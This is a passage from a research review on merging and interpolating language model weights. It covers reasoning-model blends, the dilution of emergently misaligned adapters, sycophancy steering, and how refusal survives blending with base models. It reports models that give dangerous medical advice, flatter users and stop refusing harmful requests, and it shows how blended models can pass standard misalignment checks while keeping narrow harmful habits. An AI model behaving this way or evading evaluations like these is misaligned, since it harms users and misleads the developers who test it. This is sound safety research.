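Before blending anything, Lan, Zheng and colleagues expected trouble, because the endpoints are unusually far apart. They measured the relative distance

‖θ₁ − θ₀‖ / ‖θ₀‖

which was 7.90% for the smaller Qwen3 pair and 3.78% for the larger. For two pairs of conventional fine-tuned models that had merged well, it was 0.55% and 0.64%. The differences were also spread over nearly all the weights. Since the expected error of an average grows with the square of the distance, a breakdown somewhere on the line seemed likely.

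Simple averages of both pairs of models worked at every mixing ratio, and so did merges by cruder rules, such as copying over only the weights that differed most. The distance between two models' weights was a poor predictor here of whether merging them would work, as Kwok and colleagues had also found for fine-tuned language models.

One of their tests shows that the direction of a change in the weights matters as well as its size. They deleted a random half of the differences between the two models and doubled the rest, and the model almost completely lost its ability to produce language. Each weight ends up as far from its value in the full model as it would be at the other endpoint, but the sign of the change is random. The damaged model is therefore 7.9% away from a working one, the same distance as the other endpoint, which does work.

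Yang and colleagues found it reassuring that the cosine similarity between the same two models' weights was above 0.99 in every layer. Cosine similarity gives nearly the same information here as relative distance. For two weight vectors of equal magnitude, a relative distance of 7.9% corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.997. The ruined model would also have a similarity of about 0.997, so a high value doesn't guarantee that blends will work.

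A shared training history may be a better explanation. Wu and colleagues used a measure on which smaller numbers mean more similar weights. The Instruct and Thinking models scored 0.027 against each other, 0.056 and 0.064 against the pretrained base, and 0.059 and 0.063 against the original two-mode Qwen3. They are therefore much closer to each other than to either published ancestor. They may have separated from a later, unpublished version, in which case they shared more than pretraining.

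### Is a blend like a half-trained model?

Lan, Zheng and colleagues found the sharpest gains in accuracy between λ = 0.6 and 0.7, so they tested that range in steps of 0.01, with 20 repeats. For the larger pair, most of the improvement on AIME'24 came between 0.60 and 0.63. On the harder AIME'25, it came between 0.61 and 0.65. On HMMT25, the hardest of the three, improvement began only around 0.69. The gains came in a similar order for the smaller pair. The tag cannot explain all of these gains, since Wu and colleagues found it in every AIME answer of the smaller pair by λ = 0.6.

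This reminded Lan, Zheng and colleagues of training, in which models also tend to master harder tasks later and sometimes suddenly. They propose that a blend resembles a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, from partway through training the direct model into the reasoning one. This would explain why the blends work, and why some are as accurate as the Thinking model with fewer tokens, because they would resemble checkpoints from before training made the answers needlessly long.

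One reason to doubt this idea is that no such training run is known to exist, and Lan, Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the developers used a different method. The original Qwen3 models were trained in the reverse order, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). They first learned long reasoning, and a later stage added direct answers. The misplaced tool marker is also hard to explain this way. A model halfway through training on correctly formatted examples might reason badly, but it would probably have learned the closing tag early, because the tag appears in every example.

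The later gains on harder tests may also have a simpler explanation. A solution may need several steps, all of which must be right, and the chance of getting each step right may rise smoothly with λ.

| Chance of each step being right | 10-step problem solved | 50-step problem solved |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |

As reliability rises from 90% to 95%, the score on the short problem rises by 25 points and the score on the long one by less than 8. From 95% to 99%, the score on the long problem rises by 53 points. Scores on harder tests would therefore rise later and more abruptly on any path where the model gets steadily more reliable, whether or not that path resembles training.

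A direct test would need checkpoints from a real training run between the two endpoints to compare with the blends. The yearly science models of Dong and colleagues came close to this for calendar years, and the blends performed about as well as the real model for the middle year. For reasoning, the comparison would have to include answer format, where blends are most likely to differ from real checkpoints.

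### Outliers, curvature and the remaining failures

If distance does not predict where blends of these models go wrong, outlier activations might. These are the few internal values that are far larger than the rest. *Outlier Matters* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that base models and reasoning models have different patterns of outliers, which can conflict when the weights are combined. The paper's method first reduces these conflicts, then gives the reasoning model a larger share in layers where outliers are concentrated and adjusts the shares for each prompt. On six tests, it made answers 55% shorter on average and improved accuracy by 2.4 to 5.7% compared with existing merging methods.

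Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging for Efficient Long-to-Short Reasoning*, argue that outliers are only an indirect sign of trouble. They score each layer by

curvature of the loss × (distance between the two models in that layer)²

so a layer that the two models share causes no difficulty however sensitive it is, and a large change is harmless where the loss is flat. Like Zhu and colleagues, they keep the blend closer to the reasoning model in high-scoring layers. Lowering the reasoning model's share by 0.2 cost more accuracy in those layers than in low-scoring ones.

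They tested this on a pair of models with 1.5 billion weights each. The direct model averaged 29.8% on six maths tests and the reasoning model 47.3%. Averaging their weights gave 37.5%, close to the midpoint of the two scores, 38.6%. The outlier method reached 45.6%, and the best version of the curvature method reached 48.8%, slightly above the reasoning model, with answers 60% shorter. But the curvature estimate is crude. It comes from random sequences of tokens, so it can't reflect which layers matter for maths, and it assumes that the changes in each layer have no preferred direction.

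Neither method directly explains the failure on IFEval. In both papers, merged models are evaluated mainly by accuracy and length, while the blend at λ = 0.4 failed by writing one incorrect marker after a sensible deliberation. Linking either method to this failure would require showing that conflicting outliers, or layers with high curvature, make the closing tag less likely, and that adjusting those layers restores its probability.

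## Sycophancy and misalignment: blending models with harmful and harmless traits

Neither of the Qwen3 endpoints was harmful, so an unexpected switch between them at most wasted some of the user's time and produced a badly formatted answer. A switch matters more if one endpoint gives harmful advice and the other does not. A developer might blend two such models to dilute the harm. Harmful behaviour faded much faster than the harmful model's share of the blend, rather than in proportion to it, and the part that standard tests measure faded first. When both endpoints had the harmful trait, blending barely weakened it.

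### Narrow training, broad harm

Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning a language model on code with hidden security flaws also changed its answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. They called this emergent misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, list praise for Nazis, lies about facts and dangerous medical advice among the results. Researchers usually test for it with a short set of open questions, such as what the model would wish for or how to make a quick buck. Models trained on insecure code often answered incoherently, so later researchers used bad medical advice, risky financial advice and similar data instead, as Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recount in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*

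The harm spreads widely but unevenly. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, used the original model's internal activity to measure how far 822 test prompts were from the harmful training data. The fine-tuned model tended to give less harmful answers to prompts that were further away. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over twelve combinations of model and dataset. The researchers calculated it after averaging the prompts in groups of up to 20, which makes the correlation look stronger than it is for single prompts.

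In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on harmful answers for every combination of three topics and four tasks. They found that misalignment spread more readily to new topics than to new tasks. A model trained to give bad medical advice is therefore more likely to give bad financial advice than to write misleading summaries of medical texts.

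A popular explanation is that fine-tuning gives the model an evil persona, which then answers every question. Li and colleagues object that a model told to act evil in its prompt behaves differently. Across four such models, the correlation between harmfulness and a prompt's distance from the training data averaged just −0.08. But the individual correlations ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, so the contrast with fine-tuned models is less clear than the average makes it look.

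Emergent misalignment also depends on features of the data that have little to do with harm. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice. The risky advice made the model broadly misaligned. Training on 40 safe examples then seemed to remove the misalignment so thoroughly that a second round of risky advice had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, the second round made the model misaligned again. Li and colleagues found that presenting the same content as code instead of advice reduced the rate of misaligned answers by about half on average. Results from one set of harmful adapters may therefore not carry over to another.

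### Diluting a harmful adapter

Zhou and Rodolà used publicly released adapters for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each model, one adapter was trained on bad medical advice and another on risky financial advice, and both produced broad misalignment. The researchers blended these harmful adapters with a benign one trained for an unrelated task, and separately with each other.

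Adapters can differ greatly in size, so the researchers rescaled the benign one to match. For each weight matrix, the blended change was

ΔW(λ) = (1−λ)ΔW_harmful + λcΔW_benign, with c = ‖ΔW_harmful‖ / ‖ΔW_benign‖

At λ = 0.5, the two adapters then contribute changes of equal size.

The misalignment rate is the share of coherent answers that a judge model rated as misaligned, with cut-offs of 50 out of 100 for coherence and 30 for alignment. The table shows how much misalignment each blend retained, as a percentage of a baseline. The baseline is the undiluted harmful adapter's rate if the partner is benign, and the linear interpolation between the two parents' rates if the partner is misaligned.

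| λ | Share of the first adapter | Qwen, benign partner | Llama, benign partner | Qwen, misaligned partner | Llama, misaligned partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 78% | 77% | 89% | 92% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 62% | 45% | 91% | 86% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 51% | 30% | 84% | 86% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 37% | 19% | 83% | 88% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 10% | 5% | 96% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1% | 1% | 95% | 92% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 0% | 0% | 96% | 91% |

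The Qwen blend at λ = 0.4 shows only a tenth of the harmful adapter's broad misalignment when the other adapter is benign, even though 60% of the blend is still the harmful adapter. If the other adapter shares the harmful trait, a blend with the same 60% shows nearly all of the expected misalignment. One adapter and its mixing weight are therefore not enough to predict how harmful a blend will be.

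The individual percentages are less certain than the overall pattern. In a smaller test that compared merging methods, plain averaging left Qwen with 36% of its broad misalignment at λ = 0.25, compared with 51% here. In both tests, almost none was left at λ = 0.5. More elaborate methods removed the trait at smaller values of λ. At λ = 0.1 in the smaller test, TIES kept 48% of the trait, while plain averaging kept 85%.

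### When the partner is larger or stronger

Without rescaling, λ can be a poor guide to what a blend contains. If the second adapter's changes are s times as large as the first's, its share of the combined size is

λs / (1 − λ + λs)

For s = 9 and λ = 0.1, this is 0.9/1.8, or one half. A blend that gives the second adapter a weight of 10% therefore contains equally large changes from both adapters.

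Zhou and Rodolà repeated part of the experiment with the adapters at their natural sizes, as most people would blend them. With a benign maths adapter, the pattern stayed the same. With an adapter trained for document retrieval, a 10% share removed both the broad misalignment and the harmful advice on the original topic. The blend still contained 90% of the harmful changes, so shrinking them cannot explain the result. The retrieval adapter itself must have pushed the model towards safe answers.

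An adapter with no connection to medicine could plausibly do this. When Askin and colleagues trained misaligned models further on good answers, almost any combination of topic and task brought misalignment close to zero. But a developer can't count on every benign adapter having this effect, because the maths adapter did not.

### The narrow habit lasts longer

The harmful adapters also had a narrower trait, giving harmful answers on the topic they were trained on. To measure it fairly, Zhou and Rodolà used versions of the broad test questions adapted to that topic. For example, "I feel bored" became a question about being bored in a hospital or a bank. The medical questions came with the released adapters, but Zhou and Rodolà wrote the financial ones themselves, so the medical results are stronger evidence.

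Narrow misalignment faded more slowly than broad misalignment. For Qwen's medical adapter at λ = 0.4, 37% of the narrow misalignment remained, compared with 10% of the broad. Across four harmful adapters and seven mixing weights, narrow misalignment was significantly better preserved in 22 of 28 cases, and broad misalignment was never significantly better preserved. Mixing the Llama adapters with two other benign partners gave the same ordering.

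Several checks support the ordering. Varying the judge's cut-off for alignment from 20 to 50 and for coherence from 40 to 60 left 19 to 22 cases significant and reversed none. This rules out a particular threshold as the cause of the ordering, though it doesn't test how steep either curve is. A second judge model, from a different developer, agreed with the first at a kappa of 0.79, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A person who rated 62 of the answers agreed with it at 0.80. All the experiments used adapters, so they don't show whether the ordering holds when every weight of two full models is averaged.

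The narrow habit probably lasts longer than these questions show. The question from a bored hospital visitor has a medical setting, but it doesn't ask for the kind of medical advice that the adapter learned to get wrong. The broad and narrow questions also differ only in topic, and Askin and colleagues found that topic matters less than task, so misalignment on other tasks, such as summarising, might disappear from a blend even sooner than the broad misalignment did here.

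### Passing the test and keeping the harm

A developer who blends a suspicious adapter into a benign one and asks the standard questions could see almost no misalignment, even though the blend still gives dangerous medical advice. The emergent behaviour that would normally alert the developer disappears before the dangerous advice does.

Training on mixed data, the closest alternative to blending, has a similar weakness. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

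They also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations.

| Insecure code in the training data | Standard questions | Questions that ask for the answer as a Python string |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |

Reducing the share of harmful data from 90% to 20% hardly changed the rate of misaligned answers to prompts that resembled the training data. On the standard questions, even the model trained on 90% insecure code looked safe. Individual questions could differ from the average, and some drew the most misaligned answers at intermediate proportions of harmful data.

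Nobody seems to have run this test on blended weights. The experiment with hospital questions is the closest, and its results support the same conclusion. Anyone testing a blend should therefore include prompts that resemble each parent's training data as well as general ones. This is difficult when a parent is a downloaded adapter with no description of its data.

### Why misalignment falls so steeply

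Much of the steep fall in misalignment seems to come from weakening the harmful update rather than from the benign partner teaching the model to behave well. Zhou and Rodolà also blended the harmful adapters with random weight changes of matching size, which teach the model nothing. For Qwen's medical adapter, a 25% share of random changes left 38% of the broad misalignment and 67% of the narrow. Scaling the adapter down without any partner had a similar effect. Gröger and colleagues similarly found that halving a vector trained on a harmless habit removed far more than half of its effect.

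The log-odds argument can explain this. Suppose the original model's log-odds of a harmful answer are −8 on every prompt. The full adapter raises them by 8 on a general question and by 11 on a medical one, and a blend with a neutral partner scales both increases by 1−λ.

| λ | General question: harmful answers | Retained | Medical question: harmful answers | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
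| 0.25 | 12% | 24% | 56% | 59% |
| 0.4 | 4% | 8% | 20% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 4% | 8% | 8% |

Both habits fall faster than the adapter's share, and the general habit falls before the medical one, even though every log-odds value changes evenly. The medical habit lasts longer only because it starts out stronger. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning has less effect on prompts further from the training data.

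The measured curve falls more slowly at first than the curve from the invented numbers. Averaging over several questions with different turning points could produce that shape, and Zhang and colleagues found large differences between questions, with average harmlessness scores from 73 to 99 out of 100.

Zhou and Rodolà instead favor the explanation that the adapter stores the narrow habit more redundantly. They kept random subsets of each adapter's weight changes and set the rest to zero. The narrow habit survived better in all 30 comparisons. With 60% of the changes kept, it retained about 30% of its strength in Qwen and 20% in Llama, while broad misalignment never retained more than about 10%. They also ruled out the idea that broad misalignment depends on many tiny changes. Keeping the largest quarter of Qwen's changes preserved 74% of the broad misalignment and 86% of the narrow habit,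 while keeping a random quarter preserved neither.

However, deleting random changes also weakens the whole update, so a habit that starts with higher log-odds would survive this test better even if it were not stored more redundantly. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing general and medical questions on which the undiluted model gives harmful answers equally often. If the harmful medical answers still lasted longer in the blend, redundancy would be the better explanation.

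### Why a misaligned partner preserves the trait

The same argument covers blends of two harmful adapters. If each adapter raises the log-odds of a harmful answer by 8 on the same question, their blend raises them by

(1−λ)·8 + λ·8 = 8

at every λ. Nothing weakens, because each adapter replaces what the other loses.

This requires the two adapters to change the model in compatible ways. Li and colleagues compared the directions in internal activity that separate harmful from harmless answers in models trained on different data. In Olmo, a 32-billion-weight open model, the directions for medical and financial advice were similar (average cosine similarity 0.77), while those for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 15.3%, whereas removing the medical-advice direction lowered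 it to 1.3%.

Zhou and Rodolà blended only the favourable pair, the medical and financial adapters. An equal blend of a medical adapter and an insecure-code adapter might lose most of its misalignment, even though both parents would fail the standard test. Directions in a model's activity are not the same as directions in its weights, so this prediction still needs testing. If it is right, two models that look alike on a trait can still lose it when blended.

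### An ability that neither parent has

A blend can also lack something that a jointly trained model would have. Zhou and Rodolà found this with activation oracles, the adapters that try to name another model's secret word. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained these adapters and tested them on models that play the word game Taboo, giving hints about a word without stating it. None of the oracles had been trained on this task.

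One parent oracle was trained to classify texts from a model's activity, and the other to answer questions about a model's hidden instructions. A third, the joint oracle, was trained on both kinds of data. It identified the secret word in 23.7% of cases, while neither parent exceeded 9.5%. Merges of the two parents scored between 6.2% and 12.6% across all methods and weightings. The best merge kept 84% of the joint oracle's classification accuracy, after correcting for guessing, but only 53% of its accuracy on secret words.

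To find out what was missing, the researchers looked for the combination of the parents closest to the joint oracle:

ΔW_joint = αΔW_classify + βΔW_instructions + R

The remainder R is the part of the joint oracle that no choice of α and β can supply. It made up 63% of the oracle's squared size for Qwen3-8B and 70% for Gemma-2-9B, and letting α and β differ between weight matrices barely reduced it. With R applied alone, the model named no secret words. Gradually adding R to the best combination of the parents restored the ability almost in proportion to the amount added.

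The size of R is weaker evidence than it appears that joint training taught something new, because two runs with the same goal can end with quite different weights, which would leave some remainder anyway. Training a second joint oracle with another random seed would show how much of R to expect from chance. No merge reached the joint oracle's accuracy, which is better evidence that the merges were missing something.

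This could matter for values that conflict. A model that gives advice might learn when to be blunt and when to be tactful if it is trained on both kinds of answers together. Blending a blunt model with a tactful one may not produce that ability if neither has it.

The nearly straight rise in accuracy and the collapse of misalignment could have the same mechanism, despite their different shapes. The accuracies at the two ends of the rise, 9.7% and 23.7%, correspond to log-odds of −2.23 and −1.17, which are close enough that the S-shaped curve is almost straight between them. If the log-odds changed evenly, accuracy at the midpoint would be 15.4%, only 1.3 percentage points below the straight line, and the measured curve stayed within 1.4 points of that line. Broad misalignment falls to almost zero, so its log-odds change much more.

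### Steering with two opposite fine-tunes

Instead of blending two models directly, a developer can take the difference between them and add it to a third. Fierro and Roger (2025), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, did this for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They instructed a model to be sycophantic and collected its answers to simple questions, then did the same with the opposite instruction. Next they fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set of answers, without the instructions, and computed

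θ(k) = θ_base + k(θ₊ − θ₋)

where θ₊ is the sycophantic copy, θ₋ its opposite and k the strength. Negative values of k make the model less sycophantic. They call the method contrastive weight steering.

Rofin and colleagues had used the same method to move GPT-2 between negative and positive film reviews. As in their work, the steered models lack whatever both copies learned, and strengths above ½ resemble extrapolation beyond the endpoints and carry similar risks.

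Fierro and Roger compared weight steering with activation steering, which leaves the weights alone and adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activity while it writes. Their test questions differed more from the training questions than those in earlier studies. On these questions, activation steering had surprisingly little effect on sycophancy. Weight steering had a larger effect, particularly on the model's claims and not only on its tone. The difference matters for the café adviser, who could drop the word "triumph" and still recommend signing the lease.

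Increasing the steering strength eventually damaged the model's general competence, but weight steering changed its behaviour further before this happened. Researchers have to measure the usable range for each model and trait, because a low sycophancy score means little if the model can no longer answer properly.

In another experiment, they trained a model on problems about greatest common divisors. Each problem included an answer suggested by the user, which was always right in training and always wrong in the test, so a model that had learned to agree would fail. Weight steering again reduced deference to the user more effectively than activation steering.

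They also steered models towards unethical choices on multiple-choice questions. When the models reasoned before choosing, activation steering more often produced a final answer that contradicted the reasoning. This result depended heavily on the exact format of the questions, and the comparison covered only one method of activation steering. Coherent values would require a model's stated reasons to match its choices, but few experiments on altered weights check this.

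The same arithmetic can help detect harmful training. Fierro and Roger built an "evil" direction in weight space and measured its cosine similarity with the weight changes from other fine-tuning runs. With a few exceptions, the similarity distinguished runs on data that cause emergent misalignment from harmless ones. This method doesn't require finding a question that the model answers badly. A developer could check each parent model this way before blending, though the check might miss kinds of harm that were absent from the examples used to build the "evil" direction.

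### Side effects, and traits that change more evenly

Activation steering of sycophancy has given mixed results elsewhere too. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found no single usable direction for giving in to a user's objections. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports more success with ready-made vectors for roles such as a sceptic or a judge, but some very strong settings degraded the Qwen model so much that a change in sycophancy was hard to tell from collapse.

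Part of the difficulty is that sycophancy may be several traits. Work cited in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* distinguishes insincere agreement, insincere praise and genuine agreement. A blend could be halfway between its parent models on insincere praise but no better than the worse parent on insincere agreement, and a single sycophancy score would hide the difference.

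Weight steering can also affect prompts that it should leave alone. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-ΔΘ*, used a version that edits only one type of layer to make Llama-3.1-8B refuse requests related to crime. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 42.2% to 86.0%, but refusals of harmless ones also rose, from 1.2% to 15.4%. When they restricted the change to the small set of weights that seemed to drive refusal, the model still refused 83.6% of harmful requests but only 2.6% of harmless ones.

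Some traits respond more evenly to the size of a weight change than misalignment does. In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards high or low levels of five personality traits, including agreeableness. They added each task vector to the original model at 20 strengths, from 0.1 to 2.0. A judge rated the models' interview answers on a five-point scale, and the scores had a correlation of more than 0.9 with strength. Agreeableness scores ranged from 1.1 to 4.9. As with the blends of reasoning models, this correlation doesn't prove that the scores changed evenly at every step.

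Still, there are reasons to expect a gentler curve. The original model scored 4.24 for agreeableness, between the two fine-tuned models' 1.33 and 4.69, and moderately agreeable answers are easy to write. The judge also gave partial marks, whereas the misalignment tests counted each answer as harmful or not.

Control weakened when Sun and colleagues combined all five traits. The average correlation between strength and score was 0.58 for plain addition and 0.65 for the best merging method, compared with 0.83 for describing the desired personality in the prompt. The models also followed instructions less well once the five strengths added up to more than 2.0, though a single trait at a strength of 2.0 had caused no such problem.

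## Refusing harmful requests: the line from a base model to its safety-trained version

Researchers deliberately introduced most of the harmful traits in the blends described so far. But nearly every released chat model already refuses harmful requests, and developers often publish its pretrained base too. Anyone can then blend the two, with λ as the chat model's share, and measure how much of the safety training's effect remains. The only published curve of refusal along such a line appears to come from a 2023 model, though later work on newer models measured related quantities.

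### LLaMA2 and its chat version

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) interpolated in 20 steps between the weights of LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-7B-chat. At each step they gave the blended model 80 harmful requests from the standard AdvBench set and counted how many it failed to refuse. The chat model refused far more often than the base model, and blends close to the chat model refused as reliably as the chat model itself. This surprised the researchers because earlier work had shown that a little further training can undo refusal, which suggested that any change to a chat model's weights would make it less safe.

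The base model's end of the curve is harder to interpret. A chat model takes prompts in a fixed format that includes a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), while a base model continues whatever text it receives. Peng and colleagues therefore ran the test both with and without the chat format. The base model looked safer with the format, but it had not really learned to refuse. It often repeated the system prompt, which warns against harmful and unethical content, and the keyword search used to detect refusals counted the repetition as a refusal. Answers from blends near the base model could be wrongly counted as refusals in the same way.

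A more important difference from LLaMA2 is that some newer base models already refuse harmful requests. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) reports that a Qwen base model refused 97.5% of 200 harmful requests, a LLaMA base 47.5% and a Ministral base 29.5%. It suggests that developers may now filter pretraining data for safety or add examples of safe behaviour. When the base model already refuses 97.5% of requests, interpolating toward the chat model can hardly increase refusal, at least on direct requests like these.

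### Random changes and the "safety basin"

The better-known result in the same paper comes from a separate experiment with no second model. Peng and colleagues added random changes to the weights of four chat models: LLaMA2, LLaMA3, Mistral and Vicuna. For each layer i they drew a random direction dᵢ and computed

θᵢ(α) = θᵢ + α‖θᵢ‖ · dᵢ/‖dᵢ‖

so that α = 0.25 means a change a quarter as large as the layer's own weights. All four models kept refusing while α was small, then stopped refusing within a narrow range. The researchers called the flat region a "safety basin". Scores on three school and university subjects changed gradually along a random direction and sometimes peaked slightly away from the original model.

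This step is weak evidence of where a blend would stop refusing, because the line to a base model ends at another working model, whereas a random line ends in gibberish. At α = 0.5 and −0.5, LLaMA2's sample answers were strings of disconnected words, which a keyword search would also count as a failure to refuse. But gibberish does not explain the whole step, because the model stayed fluent until α passed about 0.4 in either direction. At α = −0.25, it solved a simple sum and complied with a harmful request. At α = 0.25, it refused the request but responded that the sum was unclear. A second judge and a second set of requests gave curves of similar shape.

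The basin also depends on the prompt, so a blend's refusal curve describes its weights under one particular prompt. Peng and colleagues scored each model by roughly its average refusal rate for α between −0.5 and 0.5. An early Mistral model scored 74 with its own system prompt, 86 with LLaMA2's and 21 with none.

### Is the sharp edge special to safety?

Peng and colleagues concluded that the basin shape is unique to safety. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, however, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) also found it for maths, coding and general knowledge. They added random noise to every weight of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and measured how many coding tasks it still solved.

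| Standard deviation of the noise | Coding tasks solved |
|---|---|
| 0 | 88% |
| 0.002 | 86% |
| 0.004 | 74% |
| 0.005 | 45% |
| 0.0055 | 11% |
| 0.006 | 0% |

Chen and colleagues attribute the disagreement to how the tests were scored. They say the earlier tests of ability used the probabilities that the model gave to answers, which change smoothly, while refusal was scored as all or nothing. When they scored the same Qwen model by probabilities, its curve became smooth too.

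Peng and colleagues always took the most probable token, which probably sharpened the edge further, because an answer can flip from refusal to compliance as soon as compliance becomes slightly more probable. Even if the log-odds of refusal fell evenly, each prompt would show a perfect step, and the width of the overall edge would reflect only how much the 80 prompts differ in where they flip. Chen and colleagues doubt that thresholds explain everything, because inside the basin their models often reworded an answer and still got it right.

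The basin's size also varies with the size of the model. For Qwen2.5, the basin was hard to see at 0.5 billion weights, and at 32 billion it was nearly twice as wide as at 7 billion. Further training also affects the basin. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 3,000 harmless examples, chosen in different ways from the same dataset. The model's basin score, averaged over 100 random directions, fell from 78.5 to 65.5 with examples that produced moderate gradients, and to 48.8 with those that produced the largest. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that its method of restoring safety made safety fall more gradually as the random changes to the weights grew, so a sharp edge is not a fixed property of safety training.

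### Gemma and Qwen blended with their bases

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, October 2025) blended newer models with their bases for a different reason, which is that instruct models (trained to follow instructions and behave safely) tend to be overconfident. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so 0 is perfect.

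The researchers mainly used spherical interpolation, which follows an arc instead of a straight line. Here it gave almost the same accuracy and calibration as linear interpolation. The table shows results for Gemma-3-12B. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning, and IFEval tests instruction following. A higher ToxiGen score means safer behaviour towards toxic content, and a higher WMDP score means more knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm.

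| λ | MMLU-Pro accuracy | Calibration error | IFEval | ToxiGen | WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4% | 0.02 | 19.4% | 43.2 | 56.2 |
| 0.3 | 44.1% | 0.17 | 35.5% | 43.2 | 57.8 |
| 0.5 | 44.1% | 0.27 | 47.5% | 43.3 | 58.8 |
| 0.7 | 43.2% | 0.35 | 55.5% | 54.6 | 58.5 |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.43 | 76.2% | 58.2 | 58.3 |
| 1 (instruct) | 39.8% | 0.53 | 77.1% | 86.4 | 56.4 |

From λ = 0.1 to 0.7, the blends were more accurate on MMLU-Pro than both the base and instruct models, and better calibrated than the instruct model. The halfway blend was more than four points more accurate than the instruct model and had half its calibration error, but its ToxiGen score was almost exactly the same as the base model's. A developer who chose that blend for its accuracy and calibration would have lost nearly all of the instruct model's advantage on this safety test.

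Most of that advantage appears only in the last tenth of the line. If the score changed linearly between the parents, it would be 82 at λ = 0.9, but the actual score was 58.2. The pattern is more extreme for Qwen2.5-7B. The base scored 60.3 and the instruct model 82.8, while every blend from λ = 0.1 to 0.9 scored between 57.8 and 59.3. Hu and colleagues write that no blend is less safe than the base, but in their results all nine Qwen blends scored slightly lower than the base.

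Scores on WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge, stayed within a few points across the blends. This is only limited reassurance, because WMDP doesn't measure whether a model would help someone misuse that knowledge. For both models, the middle blends scored slightly higher than either parent, much as they did on MMLU-Pro.

The sudden drop in ToxiGen scores may not be real, for two reasons. Gemma's score was exactly 43.2 for the base and the first three blends, which suggests that they responded the same way to almost every item, so 43.2 may be the lowest score the test tends to give. Something besides the weights may also have changed between λ = 0.9 and 1, since Qwen's scores for instruction following and maths jumped there too, by 15 and 13 points. Qwen's straight-line blends suggest a similar problem. Their IFEval scores for λ = 0.3 to 0.6 were 43%, 27%, 50% and 33%, while those of the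 spherical blends rose steadily from 41% to 53%, although the two kinds of blend were within 0.2 points of each other on MMLU-Pro. An inconsistent prompt format could make scores rise and fall like this. Repeating the test in one format, with several blends between 0.9 and 1 and with requests that a safe model should refuse, would show whether the drop is real.

### Averaging a safe model with its task-tuned version

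Fine-tuning a safety-trained model on a harmless task can weaken its refusals. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, tried to undo this by averaging the model's weights from before and after the task training. Both endpoints here have had safety training, and λ is the task-tuned model's share of the average.

They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four tasks, with three training runs for each, and chose λ by task performance alone. Before task training, the model gave unsafe answers to 1.2% of the 330 harmful requests in the HEx-PHI set.

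| Task | Task score, tuned | Task score, blend | Unsafe answers, tuned | Unsafe answers, blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.68 | 0.69 | 14.8% | 6.4% |
| Medical assistance | 0.57 | 0.57 | 38.9% | 4.1% |
| Writing code | 0.74 | 0.75 | 11.7% | 4.3% |
| Using software tools | 0.96 | 0.96 | 3.5% | 2.4% |

The blends kept the new skill and recovered much of the lost safety, with the best trade-off at λ of about 0.5 to 0.6. If the rate of unsafe answers had changed linearly with λ, the medical blend in that range would have answered at least 20% of requests unsafely, five times the actual rate. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the medical blend was safer than both of the models it combined. It gave unsafe answers to 1.9% of requests, compared with 5.9% for the model before task training and 9.8% for the model after it.

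These results need not conflict with those for Gemma and Qwen, where safety scores dropped as soon as the other endpoint contributed a tenth of the blend. Farn and colleagues diluted the task training that had damaged safety, while Hu and colleagues diluted the safety training itself. In both cases, applying part of a weight change produced a disproportionately small part of its full effect, as Zhou and Rodolà found when they diluted misalignment. LLaMA2's flat stretch also fits this pattern if its safety training raised the log-odds of refusal so far above what refusal requires that a somewhat smaller increase was still enough. Nobody has tested this explanation by measuring log-odds on all three kinds of line.

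### Why safety survives random changes but not all changes

A wide basin in random directions gives surprisingly little protection against a change in a particular direction. Suppose that refusal is sensitive to only 1,000 independent directions in a model with 7 billion weights. A random change then has only about

√(1,000 / 7,000,000,000) ≈ 0.0004

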